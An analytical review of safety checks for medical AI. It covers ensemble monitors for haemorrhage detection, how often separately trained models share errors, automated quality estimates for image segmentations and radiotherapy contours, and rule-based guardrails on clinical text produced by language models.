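| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

Fang and colleagues report that EMM failed alongside the primary model in 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's summary, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, repeats the figure. It comes from dividing the 138 errors that all five networks shared with the primary model by all 2,919 scans, which is closer to 5%. That total includes 2,327 scans the primary model got right, where there was no error to catch. The 138 shared errors are about 23% of the primary model's 592 errors.

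Even to catch the other 77%, the hospital would have to treat a single dissenting network as a flag. That would also flag 848 correct answers, or 36% of them, and send 45% of all scans for review. The recommended cut-offs raise far fewer flags but also catch far fewer errors. The counts and the published accuracy gains together imply that they catch about 19% of the missed bleeds and 32% of the false positives, or roughly 120 of the 592 errors, while flagging about 65 correct answers. The 4% therefore applies to a much more sensitive setting than the one the researchers recommend.

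Of the 138 shared errors, 117 were missed bleeds. The primary model and all five networks answered "no bleed" on 964 scans, so about 12% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The share would be lower in most hospitals, because bleeds are less common there than among the test patients, 45% of whom had one. At a prevalence of 5% and the same error rates, a little under 1% of unanimous "no bleed" answers would be wrong. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence, and the "increased" label seems likely to do that.

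The shared errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds, or features such as calcification that look like blood. In 281 scans that the team annotated in detail, bleed volume was the strongest predictor of full agreement on bleeds. EMM is therefore most reassuring about large haemorrhages, which a radiologist is unlikely to miss anyway.

### Accuracy gains against false flags

The researchers resampled the test scans to imitate hospitals where bleeds are less common. For each prevalence, they calculated how much accuracy would improve if a radiologist reviewed every "decreased" answer and always got it right. The last two columns below convert their percentages into counts, using the primary model's error rates.

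| Primary model's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-flag rate | Errors caught per 1,000 scans | False flags per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

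The 38% gain applies only to positive answers. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the primary model's positive answers are right, and reviewing the flagged ones would raise that to about 63%. Stanford Medicine mistakenly describes the gain as applying to images that contain a haemorrhage. More than half of the positive answers at that prevalence come from patients without one.

Fang and colleagues found a net benefit for negative answers only at 30% prevalence. But the two percentages they compared have different denominators. The gain is relative to accuracy on negative answers, while the false-flag rate appears to be a share of all scans. The comparison also gives a missed bleed no more weight than an unnecessary second look. At 5% prevalence, a hospital would review about 18 flagged negatives per 1,000 scans and find about 4 missed bleeds among them. Many radiologists might accept that, but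 too many false flags could lead them to ignore the warnings. The study didn't test how radiologists respond.

It is also unclear which departments have which prevalence. The preprint's results section gives 30% for emergency, 15% for inpatient and 5% for outpatient settings, and Stanford Medicine likewise places the benefit for negative answers in emergency departments. But the methods section gives the institution's actual rates as 34.8% for inpatients, 9.1% for outpatients and 6.5% for emergency patients. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, found bleeds in 4.5% of emergency scans. Flags on negative answers may therefore be least efficient in emergency departments, and each department should measure its own rate before it sets a cut-off.

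### Why separately trained models share errors

Suppose the primary model and one checker each get a proportion p of scans wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of scans. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, which measures how much more often they occur together than if they were independent. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, both models are wrong on 1% of scans. With ρ = 0.3, this rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The primary model is wrong on 10% of scans in both cases, so a modest correlation raises the share of its errors that the checker misses from 10% to 37%.

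The EMM counts are far from what independent errors would produce. All five networks agreed with the primary model on 64% of the scans it got right. If the networks made errors independently and at the same rate, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 9% for each, and all five would share about one in 200,000 of the primary model's errors. They actually shared 138 of 592. Some scans are hard for every model, and those scans produce most of the correlation.

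Competing vendors' products can share errors too. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* compared BoneView and RBfracture, which look for fractures and other injuries on X-rays. Sensitivity was 89.3% for BoneView, 87.2% for RBfracture and 92.0% for the two combined. If the combination counts an injury whenever either product reports one, both products missed 8.0% of injuries. They would both have missed only 1.4% if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses would be about 0.64. RBfracture would catch only about a quarter of the injuries that BoneView missed. Specificity fell from about 89% for each product to 83.4% for the pair, because their false alarms overlapped less than their misses.

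Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, turn the correlation into an effective number of models:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Here M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This may partly explain why one of Fang and colleagues' two measures of error detection stopped improving after four networks.

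Choi and colleagues measured these correlations for models that outline structures on medical images, counting roughly the worst third of outlines on each task as failures. They built the models on 11 publicly available pretrained networks. A group of four models built on different networks was equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones on average, depending on the task. Five copies of one design, each trained on a different portion of the same data, were equivalent to 1.26. The lowest value, 1.07, came from three models that outline abdominal organs on CT. Two belonged to one released system and the third to another, but the first system's training labels were produced partly with the second system's help.

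A different name or vendor is therefore weak evidence of independence, and shared training data or labels may matter as much as a shared design. EMM's five networks differ in depth and layout, but they learned from the same scans, used the same labels and started from weights trained on the same collection of ordinary photographs. (Language models share errors as well: seven systems tested in *ClinEdge* (2026) agreed on right and wrong more often than independent failures would allow.)

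Models may also share errors on the cases that clinicians are most likely to get wrong. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two models and two dermatologists on the same skin lesions, with biopsies as ground truth. The models' errors coincided about as often as chance predicts on lesions that both dermatologists got right, but the models tended to succeed or fail together on lesions that both dermatologists got wrong. The evidence is limited to two models and two doctors, but it suggests that a clinician can't be relied on to catch whatever the second model misses.

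### A checker of the same design or a different one

In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) tested how much a different design helps. Their primary model outlines polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, on colonoscopy images. For each image, they calculated the Dice score between the primary model's outline and a checker's, and treated a low score as a sign that the primary model had failed. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score against an expert's outline was below 0.5. The primary model failed on 236 of 1,223 images from four datasets that it had not trained on.

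| Checker | Design | AUC, all images | AUC, without blank outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Different | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++ | Different | 0.938 | Not reported |
| Second copy of the primary model | Same | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM | Different, but guided by the primary model's outline | 0.863 | Not reported |

The second copy started from different random settings and was trained separately. That alone made it a useful checker, though a model with a different design did better. MedSAM did worst, although its design is the least like the primary model's. It needs a box drawn around the object to outline, and in this study the box came from the primary model's answer, so MedSAM lost much of its independence as a checker.

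The scores on all images are inflated because 177 of the 236 failures were blank outlines. Every test image contained a polyp, so a blank outline was always wrong and a one-line rule could have caught it. At its best cut-off, MedSAM flagged exactly those 177 images. For the remaining 59 failures, the published precision and recall imply that SegFormer caught about 34, with 66 false flags, and the second copy caught about 31, with 85 false flags. Using a different design therefore caught a few more errors and moderately reduced false flags. Gupta and Singla chose these cut-offs on the test images, so both results are probably optimistic.

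Blank outlines are a better reason to prefer a second model with a different design. The primary model drew nothing on 202 of the 1,248 images in the full collection. SegFormer also drew nothing on 25 of the 202, and the researchers dropped those 25 from the comparison. The second copy of the primary model drew nothing on at least 130 of the 202. Gupta and Singla scored two blank outlines as disagreement, so these shared misses count as caught. In a real colonoscopy, many frames show no polyp, so a hospital would have to treat two blank outlines as agreement. The second copy would then miss more than half of the failures in this study.

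The two scores that exclude blank outlines, 0.876 and 0.783, are also hard to compare. The researchers removed images on which either model drew nothing, which left 1,046 images with 59 failures for SegFormer and 975 images with 47 failures for the second copy. The gap between the scores is therefore uncertain, though it is in the same direction as the other results.

The two models can still agree on a bad outline. In one example, the primary model's outline had a Dice score of 0.793 against SegFormer's but only 0.467 against the expert's. Even so, using a second model was much more informative than running the first one repeatedly. Gupta and Singla ran the primary model on nine versions of each image, including flipped, brighter and blurred ones, and looked for unstable results. With blank outlines excluded, this method had an AUC of 0.621, compared with 0.876 for SegFormer on the same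 1,046 images.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of organ outlines on CT and MRI scans, found no advantage for a different design. Disagreement among five models of the same design, each trained on a different portion of the data, detected failures with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94. Disagreement between two designs, one that processes the whole volume and one that takes a few slices at a time, had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.92. However, the same-design check used five models instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. The study also left out structures that a model failed to draw at all, the cases where the second copy did worst in the polyp study. For a hospital that can run only one checker, a different design still looks safer.

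### Computing and labelled data

An extra model can take little computing power to run. The polyp checker adds one pass per image, and Gupta and Singla did their work on a single consumer graphics card. EMM adds five passes through networks that process the scan in 3D, and its developers trained them on a server with four professional graphics cards. They don't report how long a check takes per scan, which would matter in an emergency department.

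Labelled training data is usually the harder requirement to meet. EMM can check a new scan without labels, but training its networks took thousands of labelled scans. In the preprint, the benefit of more data began to level off after about 10,000 scans. The later policy brief by Fang and colleagues, which summarises the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives a lower figure of about 4,600 scans, roughly a quarter of the full dataset.

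A smaller hospital might need even fewer training scans. At 5% prevalence, EMM did best with small networks and only 918 training scans, compared with versions that used larger networks, the full training data or both. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training data, where 41% of scans showed a bleed. But large networks trained on only 918 scans generally did worst, so a developer has to match the size of the networks to the data available.

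These figures are for one task, and a hospital that also wanted to check its fracture detector would need a new set of labelled X-rays and a new set of networks. Haemorrhage is unusually favourable because a large public dataset already exists, though its licence allows only academic and non-commercial use. According to the brief, EMM's performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data under-represented some groups or differed from the test population. A hospital would therefore need enough local cases from each group to check that EMM's flags work for all of them.

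Radiology reports could supply many of the missing labels. Fang and colleagues propose using language models to extract diagnoses from existing reports. According to Carey, in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, the same Stanford lab has since trained a monitor directly on the hospital's CT scans and reports, without structured labels, and aims to check several commercial products with it. But reports contain radiologists' mistakes, so a checker trained on them may learn to miss the same bleeds that radiologists miss.

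### Whether the checker should be the primary model

If a hospital has a checker good enough to catch the primary model's errors, it might do better to use the checker's answers instead. On a yes-or-no task, the model with the lower overall error rate is always right more often when the two disagree, however strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 10% of scans, the checker on 5%, and both on 3%. The primary model alone is then wrong on 7% of scans and the checker alone on 2%, so they disagree on 9%, and the checker is right in most of those cases.

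The hospital should then show radiologists the better model's answers, but it may still want the weaker model as a checker. The better model alone makes errors on 5% of scans. If a radiologist reviews every disagreement and reads it correctly, errors fall to 3%, but this means reviewing 9% of scans. The models disagree on the same scans whichever one is primary. But when the better model is primary, 7 of every 9 flags are false, and radiologists may stop paying attention to the flags.

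Whether EMM's answer should replace the primary model's depends on prevalence. When the primary model answered "no bleed" and all five of EMM's networks answered "bleed", the networks were right about 80% of the time on the test scans. At 5% prevalence, they would be right in only about 21% of these cases, so replacing the primary model's answer would usually make it wrong. A radiologist's review makes more sense there than an automatic switch. The preprint's main text doesn't report how accurately the five networks would detect bleeds on their own, which a hospital would need to know before choosing between them and the commercial product.

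Buying a better primary model may help more than either arrangement. Järlevi and colleagues ran three FDA-cleared commercial haemorrhage detectors on the same 3,902 scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. Their sensitivities were 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3%. The best detector found 159 of the 176 known bleeds and raised 39 false alarms, while the weakest found 108 bleeds and raised 105 false alarms. Replacing the weakest with the best would mean 13 more bleeds found and 17 fewer false alarms per 1,000 scans.

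EMM's commercial primary model had a sensitivity of about 60%, close to that of the two weaker products in Stockholm. At 5% prevalence, it would miss about 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, and EMM's recommended flags would point radiologists to about 4 of them. The two studies used different patients, and the Stockholm study didn't re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products called clear, so its sensitivities may be too high. Even so, the products differ enough that a hospital should compare several on its own scans before paying for a second model to check a weak one.

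## Estimating the quality of an automatic outline without ground truth

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, an outline can be right in most places and wrong in one. Other software then uses the whole outline. On a heart scan, the software adds up the pixels inside the outline to calculate how much blood a chamber holds, so an outline that is too large gives too large a volume. In radiotherapy, planning software uses outlines of the tumour and nearby organs, known as contours, to aim the beams and limit the dose to healthy tissue. It doesn't protect any part of an organ that lies outside its contour. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* (Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues, 2022) cites a task group of American medical physicists that ranked undetected contour errors in treatment targets as the largest risk in radiotherapy planning.

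Gross failures can be rare. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) compared a commercial tool's contours of four organs with human-drawn contours in 500 patients with head and neck cancer. A gross failure was a contour whose Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, fell more than three standard deviations below its expected average. The tool failed on 24 of 2,000 contours (1.2%), and 15 of those 24 involved unusual anatomy, such as a jaw with a surgical metal plate. Another 20 contours scored as badly because the human-drawn contour was poor.

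### Reverse classification accuracy

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, proposed a way to estimate the Dice score of a single new outline when no expert has outlined the same scan. The method needs reference images that experts have already outlined, which can be the primary model's own training images.

1. The primary model outlines an organ on the new scan.
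2. Treat this outline as if it were correct, and build a small segmentation model from this one scan and its outline.
3. Use the small model to outline the same organ on every reference image.
4. Calculate the Dice score between each of these outlines and the expert's outline of the same image.
5. Take the highest score as the estimate for the new outline.

In symbols, the estimate is

max over k of Dice(F(J_k), E_k)

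where F is the small model, J_k is reference image number k and E_k is the expert's outline of it.

If the primary model's liver outline includes part of the stomach, the small model will tend to include stomach on the reference images too, and score badly on all of them. If the outline is good, the small model should score well on at least some reference images, but not on most, because a model built from one patient works only on similar patients. The average score would therefore be low even for a good outline, so the method takes the highest.

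Valindria and colleagues tested this on whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each. The best version of the small model was a registration, in which software stretches one scan until it lines up with another and carries the outline along. Its Dice estimates were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Depending on the primary model, it correctly sorted 81% to 89% of outlines into bad (Dice below 0.6), medium, and good (0.8 or more). Blank outlines made this easier, because their estimate is zero, which is correct. One primary model often drew nothing for the adrenal glands, and the share of its outlines sorted correctly fell from 81% to 76% without those that scored zero.

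Taking the highest score can also hide a failure. When the researchers deliberately weakened a primary model, the method detected the bad outlines of most organs but not of the bladder. The bladder is very bright on one type of MRI, so even a bad outline probably gave the small model enough information to find it on one reference image. A single success is enough to produce a high estimate.

### Tests on UK Biobank heart scans

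Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated quality control in image segmentation*, applied the method to heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a research study of half a million volunteers. They also reversed the registration, so the software stretches each of 100 reference scans, along with its expert outline, to fit the new scan. The quality estimate is the highest Dice score between the outline being tested and any of the stretched expert outlines. The reversal avoids distorting the outline being tested. It also makes the method much like a consistency check that uses 100 rough outlines for comparison instead of one good one.

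In the study, an outline of the whole heart counted as poor if its actual Dice score was below 0.7, and was flagged if its estimated score was below 0.7.

| Scans | Outlines | Poor outlines caught | Good outlines flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersmith Hospital | 400 | 166 of 171 | 0 of 229 | 99% |
| UK Biobank | 4,805 | 443 of 589 | 77 of 4,216 | 95% |

The check's 95% accuracy is less impressive given that passing every outline would have been right 88% of the time. The check missed 146 poor outlines, or a quarter of them. But the paper's table of rates is inconsistent with this, and fits the counts only if the check missed 77 poor outlines and flagged 146 good ones. In that case, it caught 85% of the poor outlines.

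The first test was easier partly because the researchers made the poor outlines on purpose. Their primary model was a random forest, which labels each pixel through a series of yes-or-no questions, and they cut the series short. A forest stopped after five questions is likely to make crude errors all over the heart, so its outline won't closely match any of the 100 expert ones. A real failure may be one missing piece of an otherwise good outline, which is harder to detect. The forest had also trained on the same 100 scans used in this test, so its best outlines were probably unusually good. Most outlines would therefore be either very bad or very good, with few close to the cut-off.

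The second test also used shortened forests, so even its detection rate may overstate how often natural failures would be caught. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, object that artificial outlines can give weight to failures that would never happen in practice. Researchers still use them because real failures are scarce. Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, tested their error detectors on simulated changes to the boundary and width of contours.

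Robinson and colleagues also tested the check on 900 outlines from a modern neural network without degrading them. All 900 were good and the check passed 898, so it raised few false flags, but a test with no bad outlines can't show whether it catches failures. The check did much worse on the heart muscle alone, where it classified only 5% of the network's outlines correctly. Its estimates were too low by about 0.27 on average, so a cut-off of 0.7 flagged nearly every outline. The muscle is a thin ring in cross-section, so a slight misalignment in the registration probably removes much of the overlap.

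On the 4,805 UK Biobank scans, accuracy for the heart muscle rose from 45% to 97% when the researchers estimated the average distance between the two surfaces instead of the Dice score, using a cut-off of 2 mm. Valindria and colleagues had found almost no correlation between estimated and true surface distances, but they tested this with a weaker kind of small model.

A third test, closer to real use, covered 7,250 automatic outlines that had no expert outlines for comparison. A clinical expert had scored the heart muscle outline in each scan from 0 to 6 after looking at three slices. Estimated quality generally rose with these scores, but Robinson and colleagues gave no rate of agreement because they considered the visual scores too crude for a direct comparison. In one example, the expert gave a clearly wrong outline 5 out of 6, while the automatic check estimated its quality as low. About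 92% of the outlines scored 5 or 6, so this test also contained few failures.

Each check took about 11 minutes on an eight-core computer. That is fast enough to run in the background, but too slow for staff to learn that an outline has failed while the patient is still in the scanner.

### A faster version with an error margin

*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) made the method faster in two ways. First, it uses a pretrained image model to convert every scan into a list of numbers, then retrieves the reference images whose numbers are closest to the new scan's. Eight reference images chosen this way were enough for good estimates.

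The second is in-context segmentation, which uses a large pretrained model instead of building a small model for each new outline. The software gives the model the new scan and its outline as a worked example, and the model outlines the reference images without further training. A check took 0.70 seconds with SAM 2 and 0.37 seconds with UniverSeg, two models of this kind, compared with about a minute for registration. These times are for single two-dimensional images, so a full 3D scan would take longer.

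Cosarinsky and colleagues also used conformal prediction to turn the single estimate into an interval. They take the 30th and 90th percentiles of the scores on the reference images, L and H, and widen the range by a margin q:

interval = [L − q, H + q]

The margin q is just large enough for the interval to contain the true Dice score in about 90% of the calibration outlines, whose true scores are known. Suppose L is 0.72, H is 0.86, the highest score is 0.88 and q is 0.04. The original method would estimate 0.88 and pass the outline at a cut-off of 0.7. The interval runs from 0.68 to 0.90, and because its lower end is below the cut-off, a cautious hospital would send the outline for review.

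The researchers tested the intervals on ten collections of images, including liver scans and microscope images of cells. With SAM 2, the intervals contained the true score for 82% to 95% of outlines, and fell short of the 90% target in four collections. This was probably because the calibration and test images differed, since coverage reached 90% when both came from the same distribution. The outlines also came from partly trained networks, so this study has the same problem with artificial failures.

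### Quality networks and agreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the Dice score directly from a scan and its outline. It predicts quickly, but training it requires many outlines with known scores, including enough bad ones.

An ensemble can estimate the quality of an outline without examples of failure. Each of its networks outlines the organ, and the confidence score is the average Dice score over all pairs of outlines. For example, if three networks have pairwise scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.60, the confidence score is 0.80.

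Zenk and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets covering brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid-19 lung damage. Most of the test sets included realistic changes, such as scanners or hospitals absent from the training data. They scored each method by the area under the risk–coverage curve, with 1 minus the Dice score as the error. Pairwise Dice within a five-network ensemble did best overall, and pairwise Dice between repeated dropout runs of one network was a close second. Quality networks often came third but did poorly on the Covid-19 and prostate data, perhaps because there were only 26 prostate scans to train on.

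The gains were large on the kidney and Covid-19 data. Averaged over all cut-offs, the mean Dice score of the accepted outlines was more than 0.1 higher with the ensemble's score than with a single network's average pixel uncertainty. Part of the gain probably comes from better outlines, because the measure depends on the quality of the outlines as well as on how well the score ranks failures.

A detector of unfamiliar scans was the best method on most datasets at recognising scans from a new source, but it was not the best at finding bad outlines. Many outlines on unfamiliar scans were fine, and some on familiar scans were bad.

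The benchmark left out reverse classification accuracy, so it can't show which of the two approaches is better. Pairwise Dice also misses errors that the networks share. In one kidney scan, all five networks wrongly outlined the same tissue outside the kidneys, and their agreement produced a high confidence score. A hospital with a black-box product would have to train its own networks and compare their outlines with the product's, as the polyp study did with a single checker.

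### Anatomical rules

Some outlines are anatomically impossible, and software can detect these without using the scan. A liver, for example, should be present and in one piece, and its volume should be within a plausible range.

Learned checkers can miss failures that such rules would catch. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, examined two checkers at the Mayo Clinic that decided which contours could skip human review. Of 3,968 contours, 1,167 were blank even though the organ was present, and both checkers passed all of them. Blanks made up about 76% of the contours they passed.

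The cause was the way the researchers had labelled errors. A contour counted as an error if, for example, the radiation dose inside it differed enough from the dose inside the expert's contour. A blank contour has no dose to compare, so it counted as having no error. Sending all blanks to review would have cut the share of contours passed from 38% to 9%. In a separate experiment, the researchers could not solve the problem with a stricter cut-off, because the blanks were among the contours with the lowest risk scores. (Blanks are probably rarer in practice, since many of the Mayo contours came from networks saved early in training.)

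The primary model's confidence can fail in the same way. *Beyond Ground Truth* (Mim, 2026), a study of dental X-rays, reports a nearly empty outline with a confidence of 99.96%, because almost every pixel was background and the model classified background with high confidence. Over 500 test images, confidence separated acceptable outlines from poor ones with an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Mim then combined confidence with the sharpness of the edges and the connectedness of the outline, and lowered the score if the area was implausible, which raised the AUC to 0.84.

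A hospital can base its permitted ranges on measurements from past patients. Chadalavada, Rauseo and colleagues (*Quality control of cardiac magnetic resonance imaging segmentation, feature tracking, aortic flow*, 2024) removed heart measurements more than three times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) beyond the quartiles. In 1,069 people without known heart disease, the remaining data gave much the same overall results as data that clinicians had checked by eye. This supports using the rule in research on groups, but it doesn't show that the rule catches a bad outline in one patient. The rule can miss a wrong outline that gives an ordinary volume, and it can reject a correct outline of a badly enlarged heart.

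Shape rules also miss contours that have a plausible shape but are in the wrong place. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks*, note that many faulty contours from their hospital's tool looked reasonable but were off by a few millimetres to centimetres. An earlier checker based on contour features was only 63% accurate on that tool's contours.

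### Checking radiotherapy contours at MD Anderson

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that draws contours and plans treatment for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. It had been in clinical use for more than a year when *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (2026) described it. Each clinic has to recalculate the planned doses for its own treatment machine, and *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool* (2022) describes a system that monitors the plans through this recalculation.

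Researchers at MD Anderson check contours by comparing them with those of a second, independent contouring system. In the 2019 study, the primary tool was one the hospital already used for nearly all its patients with head and neck cancer. The researchers set a Dice cut-off for each organ using 40 patients and tested the cut-offs on 20 others, with an oncologist's ratings as ground truth.

The 2022 study, on contours for cervical cancer, compared 11 measures of similarity. One of the best was surface Dice, the share of the two contours' surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other, here 2 mm. Only gaps wider than that count against a contour. Surface Dice caught 68% to 90% of unacceptable contours, depending on the structure, compared with 59% to 71% for ordinary Dice.

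| Test | Unacceptable contours caught | Acceptable contours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, only major errors unacceptable | 99% | 19% |
| Head and neck, minor errors also unacceptable | 80% | 40% |
| Cervical cancer, cut-off chosen for accuracy | 68–90% | 1–6% |
| Cervical cancer, cut-off chosen to catch at least 95% | 95–96% | 3–54% |

The head and neck figures are averages over organs and leave out the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, because the checker outlined it badly. They are also based on only about 50 major errors. In the cervical cancer study, trainee doctors drew most of the unacceptable contours by hand to imitate mistakes, and the checker had trained on 49 of the 87 patients' scans. Rhee and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the results.

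At the commercial tool's gross failure rate of 1.2%, 1,000 contours would include 12 gross failures. At its rates for major errors, the 2019 checker would catch nearly all 12 but also raise about 188 false flags, so only one flag in 17 would be justified. Rhee and colleagues argue that reviewing the flags need not take long, because the user sees both contours and can quickly choose the better one.

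When the 2022 study appeared, the hospital was still testing the check in its clinic, and the researchers said experts must review every contour anyway. In the longer term, however, Temple and Rowbottom would prefer targeted checks to human inspection of every contour, because people are likely to miss errors they seldom see.

How well human review works also depends on who does it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested whether staff would catch errors in an automated planning process. Staff caught none at the step where users upload and approve contours. The people doing that step were not trained to check contours, and the researchers concluded that a radiation oncologist must review the final contours.

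### How a high Dice score can hide a dangerous error

Suppose a spinal cord covers 50 pixels in each of 100 CT slices, and the contour is perfect except that it leaves out the last five slices. The Dice score is 2 × 4,750 / (4,750 + 5,000), or 0.97. With slices 2.5 mm apart, 12.5 mm of cord has no contour, and the planning software could send a high dose through it. A guardrail that estimated the Dice score perfectly would still pass this contour. Averaging over patients can also hide a serious failure. If 99 contours score 0.92 and one scores 0.20, the average is still 0.91.

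Distance measures can miss the same kind of error. In one of Temple and Rowbottom's patients, the tool stopped drawing a salivary gland at the level where dental fillings had spoiled the image. Their distance measure compared the two contours only on slices where both existed. The contours matched well there, so the measured distance was 7.6 mm, far below the 22.8 mm limit for that gland.

Doctors' judgments can differ from the scores in both directions. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026), reviewers rejected a lung contour with good scores in a patient with a partly collapsed lung. They accepted some contours of the oesophagus and bladder with poor scores, because the main criterion was how easily a person could correct them.

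In radiotherapy, a more direct question is how much an error changes the dose. The review *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026) notes that a small difference between contours may or may not change the dose enough to matter. One of Moon and colleagues' error labels compares the maximum dose and the dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ of the organ, so it could reflect a small missing piece in the path of a beam. But computing this label requires an expert's contour for comparison. For a new patient, a checker would have to use a second model's contour or a predicted dose instead. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (2025) uses a predicted dose for organs in the brain.

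## Fixed rules and uncertainty scores for generated medical text

There are many correct ways for a language model to write a discharge summary or answer a patient's question. "Stop warfarin before surgery" and "withhold warfarin preoperatively" share one word and give the same instruction. "Hydroxyzine 25 mg" and "hydralazine 25 mg" differ by a few letters, but the first drug treats itching and the second lowers blood pressure. A measure of overlap, like the Dice score for outlines, would rate the second pair as more similar, even though only the first pair matches in meaning. One wrong drug name can also matter more than the rest of the note. Guardrails for text therefore either check for specific errors with fixed rules or estimate how uncertain the model was about what it wrote.

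### Rules that need no model

A fixed rule is an ordinary program that picks out items such as drug names and doses and compares them with the patient's record or a reference table. The examples below are invented.

| Rule | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Dose arithmetic | 1,800 mg of paracetamol for a 12 kg child, when 15 mg per kg gives 12 × 15 = 180 mg |
| Units | Levothyroxine in milligrams instead of micrograms |
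| Allergy conflict | Amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy |
| Required fields | A discharge summary with no list of medicines |
| Emergency routing | A message about a seizure, which gets a fixed text about emergency care instead of a generated answer |

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input, and a clinician can see why it raised a flag. But a rule that flags amoxicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy works only if the patient's record lists the allergy and the rule's drug table lists amoxicillin as a penicillin.

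Abdullah, Cambria and Živković tested a checker of this kind as a baseline in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026). The checker compared a model's recommendations with known contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) and preset physiological limits. The model rewrote any answer that raised an alert, up to three times. Physicians still found physiologically impossible statements in about 10% of the answers, probably because the checker covers only those contraindications and limits. The scenarios were synthetic and meant to provoke such errors, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

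Rules can also pass an answer that is well formed but clinically wrong. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five sets of rules between a language model and its user, covering the answer's format, required content, the limits of the model's authority, tool use and consistency. If an answer breaks a rule, the model can try to repair it, and a clinician takes over if the repair fails. On 2,935 scenarios based on patient encounters at three hospital sites, 24.9% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule without the checks. With the checks, 98% of answers went through, and none of the texts that users would have seen broke a rule.

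An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of these outputs without knowing which ones the checks had passed. The physician rated 5 of the 30 passed outputs as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result or a missed acute neurological problem. With only 30 outputs, the true share of passed outputs that are harmful could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The physician rated none of the 20 stopped outputs as harmful, but apparently saw the replacement message, which advises the user to consult a provider, in place of the original text. The review therefore can't show how many of the 20 were false flags.

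### Matching drug names in safety reports

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects, a task known as pharmacovigilance. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) presents three guardrails for a small language model that turns Japanese reports to the drug company GSK into English narratives. Experts judged only 73 of 210 narratives clinically accurate and found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127.

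The first guardrail converts each incoming document into a list of numbers and measures its distance to the nearest reports in the training data. A document far from all of them is probably not a side-effect report, and the system can discard it or send it to a person. The researchers mixed 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports, with real reports. The distance separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.80.

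The second guardrail is a program that searches the Japanese report and the English narrative for every drug in GSK's dictionary and every side effect in a standard medical dictionary. It treats a drug's brand and generic names as the same, and flags any term that appears in only one of the texts. In a random sample of 20 narratives, it caught every drug name the model had invented.

The program did not catch every misspelling. If a narrative spells a drug correctly once and wrongly later, the correct spelling matches the source, and the program ignores the wrong one because it is not in its dictionary. Side effects were harder to match than drugs because reports often describe them in everyday words. Many side-effect terms had no match even in the human translations, so a hospital or company using this check should expect many false flags on them.

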